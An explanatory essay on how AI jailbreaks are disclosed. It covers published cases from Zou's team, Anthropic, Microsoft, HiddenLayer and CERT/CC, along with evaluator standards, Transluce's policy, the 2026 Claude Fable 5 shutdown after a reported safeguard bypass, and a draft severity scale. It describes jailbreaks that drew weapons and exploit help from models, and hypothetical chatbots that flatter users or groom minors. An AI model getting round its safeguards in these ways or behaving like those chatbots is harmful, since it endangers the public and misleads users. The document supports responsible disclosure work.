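The Frontier Model Forum has since released the first version of a shared scale for cyber jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*. If developers publish the grades they give, a common scale should make it easier to see whether two developers take the same problem equally seriously.

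None of these cases shows whether publicity led to a fix that a private report would not have, because the cases differ in both who reported the jailbreak and what kind of jailbreak it was. Government testers can contact developers directly, while hobbyists often have only X, so private reports may appear to work partly because of who sends them. A jailbreak that goes viral is usually easy to copy, and its exact wording may be easy for a developer to block.

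The public record is also incomplete. When a developer quietly fixes a reported jailbreak, an NDA may prevent the finder from mentioning it, so outsiders probably hear about too few of the private reports that succeed. They also don't hear about most of those that fail. Barton-Cooper's failed report is known because he wrote about it, which someone under an NDA couldn't do. Developers know how often each kind of report leads to a fix, but they benefit from announcing the successes.

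Even complete records would leave some doubt about whether publicity prompted a fix, because the developer might already have been working on it when the jailbreak became public. A clearing house could test this with an experiment on harmless jailbreaks, such as those that make a homework helper swear. It would report each one privately, randomly assign it an announced publication deadline of 30 or 90 days, and check how soon it stopped working. If developers fixed the jailbreaks with 30-day deadlines much sooner, that would be strong evidence that deadlines matter. The result might not apply to jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons, because developers already have more reason to fix those quickly, and a clearing house couldn't responsibly threaten to publish the prompts.

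## What practitioners were doing by 2025

By 2025, software researchers had long used Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline as a reference point, but people who found jailbreaks had no accepted timetable. They had to decide for themselves whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish. Some habits were common, and evaluators later began to write them down.

### Five disclosures

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, described an automated way to produce jailbreaks. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, told the companies whose closed models it had attacked before publishing the method with working code. It argued that full disclosure was justified because similar techniques had already appeared and any determined group could have discovered this one.

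Anthropic gave a similar reason in April 2024, when it published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, about a weakness in its own models and its competitors'. It had already briefed academics and rival developers in confidence. It expected somebody else to discover the method soon, and it thought the models of the time couldn't yet cause catastrophic harm, so developers had a chance to deal with the problem before stronger models arrived. The second reason has weakened. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was outscoring virologists on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

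Microsoft announced a jailbreak called Skeleton Key in June 2024, describing the technique and naming the models on which it worked. It had already shared its findings with other developers and added protection to the models it manages for customers.

The other two disclosures came a day apart and were very different. HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems, announced a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry on 24 April 2025. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) listed 21 models from eight companies and marked the technique as effective on all of them, though three needed minor adjustments. They printed the working prompts in full, with sample requests on biological and nuclear subjects. On the same page, they warned that anyone with a keyboard could now get such help.

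HiddenLayer's announcement doesn't mention warning any developer first, though the company may have done so. HiddenLayer called the weakness difficult to patch, which by Bargury's reasoning would make a private warning pointless. But it also recommended its own monitoring product as part of the remedy.

On 25 April, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), an advisory about two other jailbreaks, which David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had reported to it. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other affected seven of the same eight. According to the advisory, CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, so they had between 17 and 50 days' notice. The advisory lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date for notifying Microsoft.

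| Date | Finder | Told beforehand | Notice | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Companies running the closed models | Not stated | Method, code, success rates | Little |
| April 2024 | Anthropic | Academics and rival developers | Not stated | Method, success rates, partial defences | Parts of the harmful answers |
| June 2024 | Microsoft | Other developers | Not stated | Method, affected models | Answers on subjects such as bioweapons |
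| April 2025 | HiddenLayer (McCauley and colleagues) | Nobody mentioned | None mentioned | Working prompts, affected models | No prompts |
| April 2025 | Kuzsmar and Liddle, through CERT/CC | Seven developers | 17 to 50 days | General description, affected services | Full prompts and answers |

Only CERT/CC said how much notice it gave developers. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer had three months or an afternoon to prepare, so they learn very little from a claim of responsible disclosure.

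CERT/CC had already treated a jailbreak as a reportable vulnerability in January 2025, in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025). The April case tested whether the process could handle several developers at once, with mixed results. The advisory reports that various companies sent statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but it reproduces only DeepSeek's statement and records that the other six companies sent none. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protection. Customers couldn't tell from the advisory which services were now safe.

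### Five informal norms

These cases, together with others from the same period, support five norms. Practitioners followed some of them far more consistently than others.

1. **Tell affected developers before publishing a general method.** Finders did this in four of the five cases. So did the team that made GPT-3.5 recite its training data, and the Italian researchers who wrote jailbreaks in verse. HiddenLayer is a possible exception. The norm was weaker outside this group of prominent disclosures, since Longpre found that some people told only one of the affected companies and others told nobody.

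2. **Do not wait indefinitely for a fix.** All five disclosures appeared while the underlying weakness remained, and in none of them did a developer other than the finder control the date. This was the most consistent of the five norms among people free to publish. It did not protect testers who had signed an open-ended NDA.

3. **Describe the weakness and how often it works, but remove harmful answers.** Finders followed this only in part. CERT/CC left out the prompts and answers but gave no success rates. HiddenLayer gave a "yes" for each model, which doesn't distinguish a prompt that works every time from one that works now and then. Zou's team measured success carefully but also released code that others could run.

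4. **Tolerate open posting of low-harm prompts.** Developers mostly did, though perhaps because they didn't care. Pliny went on posting jailbreaks and still got paid testing work. OpenAI's later decision to exclude prompts that merely make a model rude from its safety bounty fits the same attitude.

5. **Keep CBRN findings private.** Government institutes and specialist biology evaluators followed this most closely. It was more reliable for the model's answers than for the methods that produced them.

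Government institutes stated their version of the fifth norm openly. According to AISI, its Canadian counterpart argued for as much transparency as possible, combined with "selective disclosure", which means withholding CBRN details, cyber test data and insights into jailbreaks. This is meant to prevent misuse and contamination. Once test questions are public, a model may learn the answers during training, making its later scores less informative.

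The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also asks evaluators to explain what their tests represent. For example, it distinguishes typical users from specialists and malicious users. Such an explanation would have helped readers of HiddenLayer's list. A model that produces forbidden text for a security researcher has clearly failed to refuse, but the list doesn't show whether a novice could follow the answer or an expert would learn anything from it.

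The norms conflict when someone finds a universal jailbreak. The first three call for the finder to warn developers and then publish a description, because the method is general, but the fifth calls for keeping it private, because it may unlock help with weapons. In 2023 and 2024, finders usually published the method and left out the worst answers. Anthropic did so with its own discovery in April 2024, but it now requires outsiders who look for universal biology jailbreaks in its bounty programme to sign an NDA.

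That change has two possible explanations. Anthropic's models became more capable, so a method that seemed safe to publish in 2024 might not be safe to publish now. A company also has more control when it publishes its own findings than when a stranger publishes them. Both explanations are probably true, but the first would only justify keeping the method secret, not the fact that it exists.

### Why groups behaved differently

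Academics could easily follow the norm of warning developers before publication, because a paper takes months to write and review, and giving some weeks' notice rarely delays it. They found it harder to withhold their methods, since other researchers need them to check the results. Zou's team could defend releasing its code on those grounds.

Even a short delay can be a problem for a hobbyist who wants to be first to break a new model, because the developer could block the jailbreak before anybody sees it. But not all hobbyists post their jailbreaks themselves. CERT/CC credits Kuzsmar and Liddle by name without mentioning any company or university, and both let a coordinator handle publication.

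Security firms had commercial reasons to publish dramatic findings, but Microsoft also had a reason to warn competitors first. It makes and hosts models, so it will sometimes need a warning itself, and if it embarrassed Google or Anthropic without notice, they might do the same to it. Anthropic had the same reason to brief its competitors. HiddenLayer sells protection for other companies' models, so it has less to fear from retaliation.

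Professional evaluators' practices depended largely on their contracts. Longpre and Appel distinguish evaluation by a developer's own staff, by people under contract, and by people with no contract, with grey areas between them. An evaluator who tests a model before release gets information nobody else has, and sometimes a version without safeguards, in return for accepting limits on publication. An outsider using an ordinary account accepts far fewer limits, though the terms of service still apply.

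These differences make it misleading to treat the most common practice among public disclosures as the norm. A contracted tester who reported a serious biology jailbreak privately and said nothing in public would have followed the fifth norm perfectly, but would not appear in the count.

### A standard for evaluators

Evaluators began to turn such habits into written commitments at the end of 2025. On 4 December, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testing organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's *Governance* describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist, and says Transluce founded and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among the other founding members, and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

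AEF-1 covers matters such as access, conflicts of interest and an evaluator's control over its conclusions. Under Requirement 5.4, as Transluce summarises it, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations.

As worded, the requirement obliges an evaluator to have a policy but leaves most of its content open. One organisation could promise to publish after 30 days and another after 200, and both could comply. A developer can still read the policy before granting access, and outsiders can compare the evaluator's conduct with its promise. If the evaluator agrees to wait longer than its policy allows, it has to explain why.

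SecureBio, a member that tests whether models could help with biological weapons, applies the standard to especially sensitive results. It gives developers its reports before publication so they can identify confidential business information. It may redact that information and hazardous biological details, but it doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings. When it redacts something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

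If a jailbroken model gave useful help with 12 of 20 dangerous tasks in a test, SecureBio could withhold the tasks and answers but still publish the score, describe the model it tested and say that the redactions didn't change its judgement. Readers would have to trust SecureBio about the details, but the developer couldn't reduce the result to a vague sentence about "ongoing improvements".

SecureBio also publishes its own assessment alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, as it did for GPT-5.5, so that readers needn't rely on the company's account. Readers did have to rely on that account for AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI disclosed the jailbreaks in its own safety report. SecureBio makes an exception for intellectual property, however, and readers can't check whether a developer is using it too broadly.

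Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, an evaluator receives a generous job offer from the company whose model he is testing, and worries that he will lose the job and future invitations if he writes a bad report. Bak-Coleman says the rules require evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but don't expressly bar the competitor from controlling them. He also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

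An evaluator who wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to grant one more extension or to describe a jailbreak in milder words. AEF-1 can require evaluators to disclose money they have already received, but no checklist can reveal a developer's decision not to invite an evaluator back. Bak-Coleman's criticism therefore strengthens the case for a fixed publication period, because an evaluator with a standing rule has less to negotiate each time.

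### What Transluce promises

Transluce, a non-profit, adopted the first version of its disclosure policy on 27 August 2026. The policy divides flaws into two categories and treats them differently.

A security vulnerability is a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious users could exploit to cause concrete harm in the near term, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. Most are conventional software flaws. Transluce also includes a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. These weaknesses either involve a high-priority danger, such as biology or cyberattacks, or apply so broadly that people could use them for such purposes.

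Most of what Transluce studies falls into the category of behavioural flaws, which includes flattery, deception, manipulation and hate speech. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer at all. It asks whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether keeping the flaw private would protect the public or merely prevent people from choosing a safer product.

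The policy's treatment of universal jailbreaks doesn't perfectly fit its definition of a security vulnerability. The third condition requires a specific fix, and a developer may have no complete fix for a universal jailbreak. Developers can often retrain a classifier to block the reported method, which might be specific enough. Even if retraining failed, the policy would still classify the jailbreak as a security vulnerability because of its breadth, so severity appears to matter more than the third condition. This is sensible, but the definition would be clearer if it included that priority.

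For security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of notifying the developer. The two sides can agree to extend the deadline if the developer shows a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Sixty days is longer than any of the notice periods in CERT/CC's April 2025 advisory. If the flaw may also affect other companies' models, Transluce may tell those companies and the services that host the models.

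Several exceptions determine how much these promises are worth:

- Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make CBRN materials. It mentions open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch as cases where this is especially relevant. It may give a developer more detail than it gives the public.
- It may keep back some of its attack prompts so that it can test whether a fix works on examples the developer hasn't seen.
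- It may refuse advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
- If it signs an NDA to get privileged access, the NDA may prevent it from following its normal practice. It promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement permits.
- It may redact sensitive personal information.

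The exception for retaliation gives developers a reason to treat outside testers decently, because a company that bans or threatens them may first learn about its next flaw from the news. But withholding notice would also hurt the company's customers. If the flaw lets strangers read private conversations, those customers need the developer to hear about it before attackers do, however badly the developer has behaved. Under the policy, Transluce "may" withhold notice but doesn't have to, so it can still warn a hostile developer when other people would suffer.

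The exception for NDAs matters most for future work. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, signed by more than 200 people, calling on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators. Embedded evaluators would see far more than outsiders do, but they would probably work under agreements that could override a 60-day limit. A clause in an unpublished contract might then determine whether the public learned about a serious jailbreak.

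### Two findings under the policy

Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak in the public chatbot made by Alder, one of the invented companies from the clearing-house example. The jailbreak works on weapons-related requests and also affects Birch's chatbot. Transluce treats it as a security vulnerability and notifies both companies on 1 March, so it would normally publish by 30 April.

Transluce has 40 prompts that use the method. It sends 30 to Alder and withholds the other ten. On 10 April Alder reports that it has fixed the problem, and all 30 prompts now fail. But six of the withheld ten still work, which suggests that Alder has blocked particular wordings without learning to recognise the method. If Transluce had sent all 40, it might have mistaken this for a complete fix.

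Alder shows Transluce its retraining work and asks for three more weeks. Transluce agrees, and on 21 May it publishes a general description, the success rates before and after the fix, and the dates it contacted each company. It leaves out the prompts because they could still help someone get dangerous instructions from a model with weaker safeguards. If Alder had ignored the warning, Transluce could have published the same kind of report on 30 April and noted that Alder never replied.

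If Transluce had found the jailbreak while testing an unreleased model, the 60-day limit wouldn't apply, because it covers only systems available to the public. An NDA with Alder might also prevent Transluce from warning Birch. Birch's users would face the same danger, even though they had no say in the agreement.

Suppose Transluce gives Alder's chatbot 200 hopeless business plans, including one for an umbrella shop in a desert, and finds that it praises 170 of them. This flattery is a behavioural flaw, so Transluce has no standard notice period to follow. If the cause is a broad tendency that researchers don't yet know how to remove, waiting 60 days to publish would achieve little. The finding would be of almost no use to a criminal, but a user about to spend her savings on a bad plan would benefit from hearing about it immediately. Transluce could reasonably publish at once, with examples.

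Notifying Alder before publishing would make more sense if the flattery had begun with last week's update and Alder could reverse it within a day. Even then, Transluce would have to weigh a quick, orderly correction against another day of bad advice, and it might tell Alder in the morning and publish that afternoon.

Transluce also counts a chatbot's sexual grooming of minors as a behavioural flaw, but this kind is harder to publish. A report that a chatbot does this would help parents keep their children away from it, while the exact prompts might help an abuser. Transluce's policy would let it publish the warning immediately and send the prompts only to the developer.

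## The Claude Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

Within three days of the release of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken it and researchers at Amazon privately reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic dismissed the public claim. The private report reached the US government, which imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The informal norms of 2025 barely covered finders who take a jailbreak to a government that can stop a product.

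### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much heavier safeguards, because Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. When a request to Fable 5 triggers the safeguards in a sensitive field, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and that nobody objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

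Pliny made his claim shortly after the release, posting screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek, in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Opus 4.8, which takes over sensitive questions, may have written the answers that Anthropic said weren't Fable 5's. Anthropic added that people can talk nearly any language model out of a refusal, but that doing so doesn't switch off the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. It said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed those classifiers. The reply is coherent, but outsiders had only the company's word for what its records contained.

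Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to restrict. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, the company called administration officials to share its findings. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, personally raised the matter with senior officials, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, though Axios doesn't name them or report what they said. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Jassy met officials including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The officials decided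 to cut off access, and President Trump approved this soon afterwards.

Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, from using either model, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

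### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI "czar", gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports in detail. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

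Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of his account was second-hand. But Nolan recounts that senior White House officials told Politico much the same thing. They said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that the export controls were a last resort.

The government had a serious argument. Anthropic itself said it could safely give the public a model with Mythos's abilities because of the safeguards. Sacks said the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and he thought a way to operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. According to the security news site CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Officials were deciding within a day, when nobody could be sure how broadly the method worked.

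Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, describes a much smaller problem. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

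Anthropic also pointed out that it had never promised perfect safeguards. It had said at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring. Testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, hardly any developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

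The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to Politico, Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. If the company considered the finding harmless, it would have seen nothing urgent to fix, and an official who considered it dangerous would have taken that as a refusal.

In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only that the model had identified flaws. On 30 June, the company acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns had already said that those concerns centred on this ability. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the activities it expected its classifiers to block.

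The company answered that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If so, an attacker would have gained nothing from that example. But the safeguards had apparently let through the kind of output they were built to stop, and Amazon had a reasonable basis for telling someone.

### What is still disputed

It isn't publicly known whether Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it told the government. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, summarises Sacks as saying that the administration notified Anthropic of the jailbreak. That suggests the company first heard of it from officials, but doesn't establish it, since Amazon may have told Anthropic as well. The answer matters a great deal for judging Amazon's conduct, because going to the government is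 close to coordinated disclosure only if the finder has first warned the developer and got nowhere.

It is also unclear who wanted the tests. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Amazon may have run the tests on its own initiative and mentioned them when asked, since a request for feedback isn't necessarily a request to look for jailbreaks.

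The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to talk the company into withdrawing the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". A source familiar with the company told Nolan that nobody had mentioned such a threat before. The morning's conversations might have concerned the jailbreak without anyone calling it a threat to national security, which would make both accounts technically true. The formal order arrived more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call, so the 90-minute deadline passed without immediate consequences.

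The weakest claim is that a group linked to China had gained access. Its only source is an unnamed person who told Albergotti that this suspicion was part of the reason for the order. Albergotti couldn't establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak. Nolan writes that the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's article mentions only access to Mythos. The difference matters because somebody with access to Mythos itself wouldn't need to jailbreak Fable 5, and blocking Amazon's method wouldn't keep them out.

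### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it and thought the government had misunderstood it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request about this code but complied with another, which Moussouris considers an ordinary request for a defender to make. Turning the results into test scripts also took several manual steps.

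"That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote, calling it the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. According to a photo caption in Kahn (2026), Fortune's article about her review, she found that "the jailbreak was easy", but in her own text she disputes that there was a jailbreak.

Whether she is right depends on what the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The homework helper could have a safety margin too. If its maker blocked the word "hell" altogether, a pupil who got the helper to describe Hell, a village in Norway, would have bypassed the filter without making the helper swear.

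Anthropic put Amazon's finding in this category and called it a minor jailbreak. It reserves more serious labels for jailbreaks that unlock a specific harmful ability or a range of them. Moussouris wouldn't call the finding a jailbreak, and Sacks called it serious. All three were describing the same tests, but they disagreed about how dangerous it was to get past the model's refusal.

Moussouris had relevant experience on both sides of the dispute. She advises the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and once helped renegotiate an international export agreement whose 2013 wording had accidentally covered people who report software flaws. But she read the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her. She and other security professionals also signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls. The letter is good evidence that defenders value these models, but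 it is of little help in judging what Amazon found because, by her account, her colleagues hadn't read the report.

### The fix and the return

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order. CyberScoop reports that the company had reached an agreement with the Commerce Department that included new safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

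The main safeguard was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. For the examples in Amazon's report, then, the fix takes almost nothing away from an attacker. The classifier would be more useful against someone who applied the technique to harder flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find.

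As Tom's Hardware notes, the classifier targets the reported prompt and does not change the model's abilities. Anthropic gives no figure for how well it stops variants. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong if "fix" means blocking the reported technique, but right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, so they must use a weaker model whenever the classifier flags a request.

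The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate less than three weeks earlier.

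Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to notify officials promptly of significant jailbreaks. So anyone who reports a significant jailbreak to Anthropic can expect the government to hear about it. Some finders will welcome that, but it gives someone like Pliny, who withheld a later jailbreak because he feared more bans, another reason not to report.

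### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Officials and Anthropic had argued about whether a jailbreak was serious without an agreed way to measure severity. After the model's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

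An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain** is the jailbreak's uplift. It gets the top score of 4 if the answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up an expert. Answers that an expert would have to sort into good and bad score lower.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the method works on. A method that works on a single flaw scores 0.
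- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the method into a working attack, once they have it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

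Assessors can raise the level calculated from the total but can't lower it. They might raise it because a single answer was dangerous enough on its own, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others. The rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing level and then explaining it away. However, a developer can still score the axes leniently, especially the first, where a zero ends the process.

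If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would probably get that zero. This would suit Anthropic, which drafted the scale during the dispute. But it is sound to compare a jailbreak with tools attackers already have, and an independent tester could repeat the comparison. An official might object that a score based on what a method has already produced could miss what it would produce next. Assessors could raise the level to allow for this, but the draft doesn't require them to.

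### One jailbreak, scored twice

Suppose Ben, a security tester, finds a jailbreak that makes a model write working attacks on several kinds of website. The scores in this example are invented. Capability gain runs from 0 to 4, and we assume the other axes do too.

| Axis | Ben tells only the developer | Ben posts the method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 |
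| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |

Posting the jailbreak adds four points, even though the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. Ease of weaponisation stays the same because assessors score it as if the attacker already had the method. Whether the extra points raise the level depends on where the boundaries between levels fall. If Ben published only a general description, the discoverability score would presumably be in between.

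A confidential method also scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work. If Ben's method took less work to find, it scores zero only if he counts as a "trusted reporter", a term the draft doesn't define. A company such as Amazon would presumably qualify, but a pseudonymous hobbyist might not, even if he kept the method just as secret.

The draft also has two rules that can conflict. A method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, while one "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets the full score. Amazon's technique seems to fit both descriptions, since a trusted partner reported it privately and, on Moussouris's account, any defender might have asked for the same thing. The second rule should take priority, because others would find the method anyway. If it does, posting a jailbreak that easy would not raise its score.

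The scale counts publication only as a danger and gives no credit for warning users or other developers. People who favour posting might object, but the omission is reasonable for a measure of severity, which is meant to help a developer decide how urgently to respond. A higher score does not prove that the finder behaved badly.

### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a HackerOne programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks in the model. Unlike participants in Anthropic's biology bounty, they don't sign an NDA. Anthropic offered no payment when it announced the programme, but said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as any that attackers were already using against power grids, it promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed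 the danger.

Finders can warn other developers, and can publish after coordinating the timing, as Anthropic's general disclosure policy already allowed. Researchers who care about credit or their right to speak may prefer these terms to a $35,000 bounty with an NDA, but those who test for a living may not, because finding a serious jailbreak in a well-defended model can take weeks. Finders also have to agree on a publication date with the company, so they can't impose a deadline as Project Zero does.

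The programme probably wouldn't have prevented the shutdown, since Amazon called the White House even though it could already contact Anthropic directly at any time. A logged report would at least have shown when Anthropic first heard of the jailbreak and how it replied.

### Consequences for posters, reporters and withholders

The strongest argument for posting is that hundreds of millions of people lost a product because of a report that hardly anyone could read. If Amazon had published it, security researchers could quickly have tried the same requests on weaker models and told officials what they found. Given Anthropic's results, attackers would have learned very little. This argument relies partly on hindsight, though. Amazon's researchers had some basis for comparison because they had also tested an Opus model, but on Thursday evening they couldn't be certain that the technique would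 uncover only minor flaws.

Pliny's post is less encouraging for that side. Anthropic denied the claim and isn't known to have changed its safeguards in response. But the post may have influenced the government. CyberScoop reports that officials were alarmed by both Amazon's report and another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release, a description that fits Pliny. Anthropic's account of the order mentions only Amazon. If CyberScoop is right, a claim that Anthropic considered empty helped take a model away from everyone, the opposite of what Pliny wants.

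Supporters of private reporting can fairly reply that this wasn't the process they recommend, since barely a day passed between Amazon's first call and the shutdown. In the clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, outside specialists would judge how dangerous the answers were. A specialist could have run the same requests on weaker models and given officials the results before they acted. The government could still have ignored those results, but they would have come from somebody other than Anthropic, which wanted to keep selling the model.

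Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the shutdown could also discourage developers from being transparent with the government about their models. A developer that expects a narrow jailbreak to lead to a ban might avoid looking for jailbreaks, or argue harder that each one is trivial. Anthropic's promise to notify officials counters this incentive, but the promise applies only to Anthropic.

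The technique became hard to keep secret once people began to argue about its severity. Anthropic described it in general terms on the night of the order, and Moussouris described it more fully. They wanted to show that it was harmless, which was hard to do without explaining it. By Monday it was in the news. Others may therefore reveal a method that its finder has kept secret as soon as the finding becomes controversial.

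All of this comes from one unusual case. The company that found the jailbreak had a chief executive who could telephone senior officials, so the case is weak evidence of what happens to a stranger's report. Anthropic was already fighting the government in court, after the Pentagon's suppliers had been told to treat it as a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or was extreme caution about national security.

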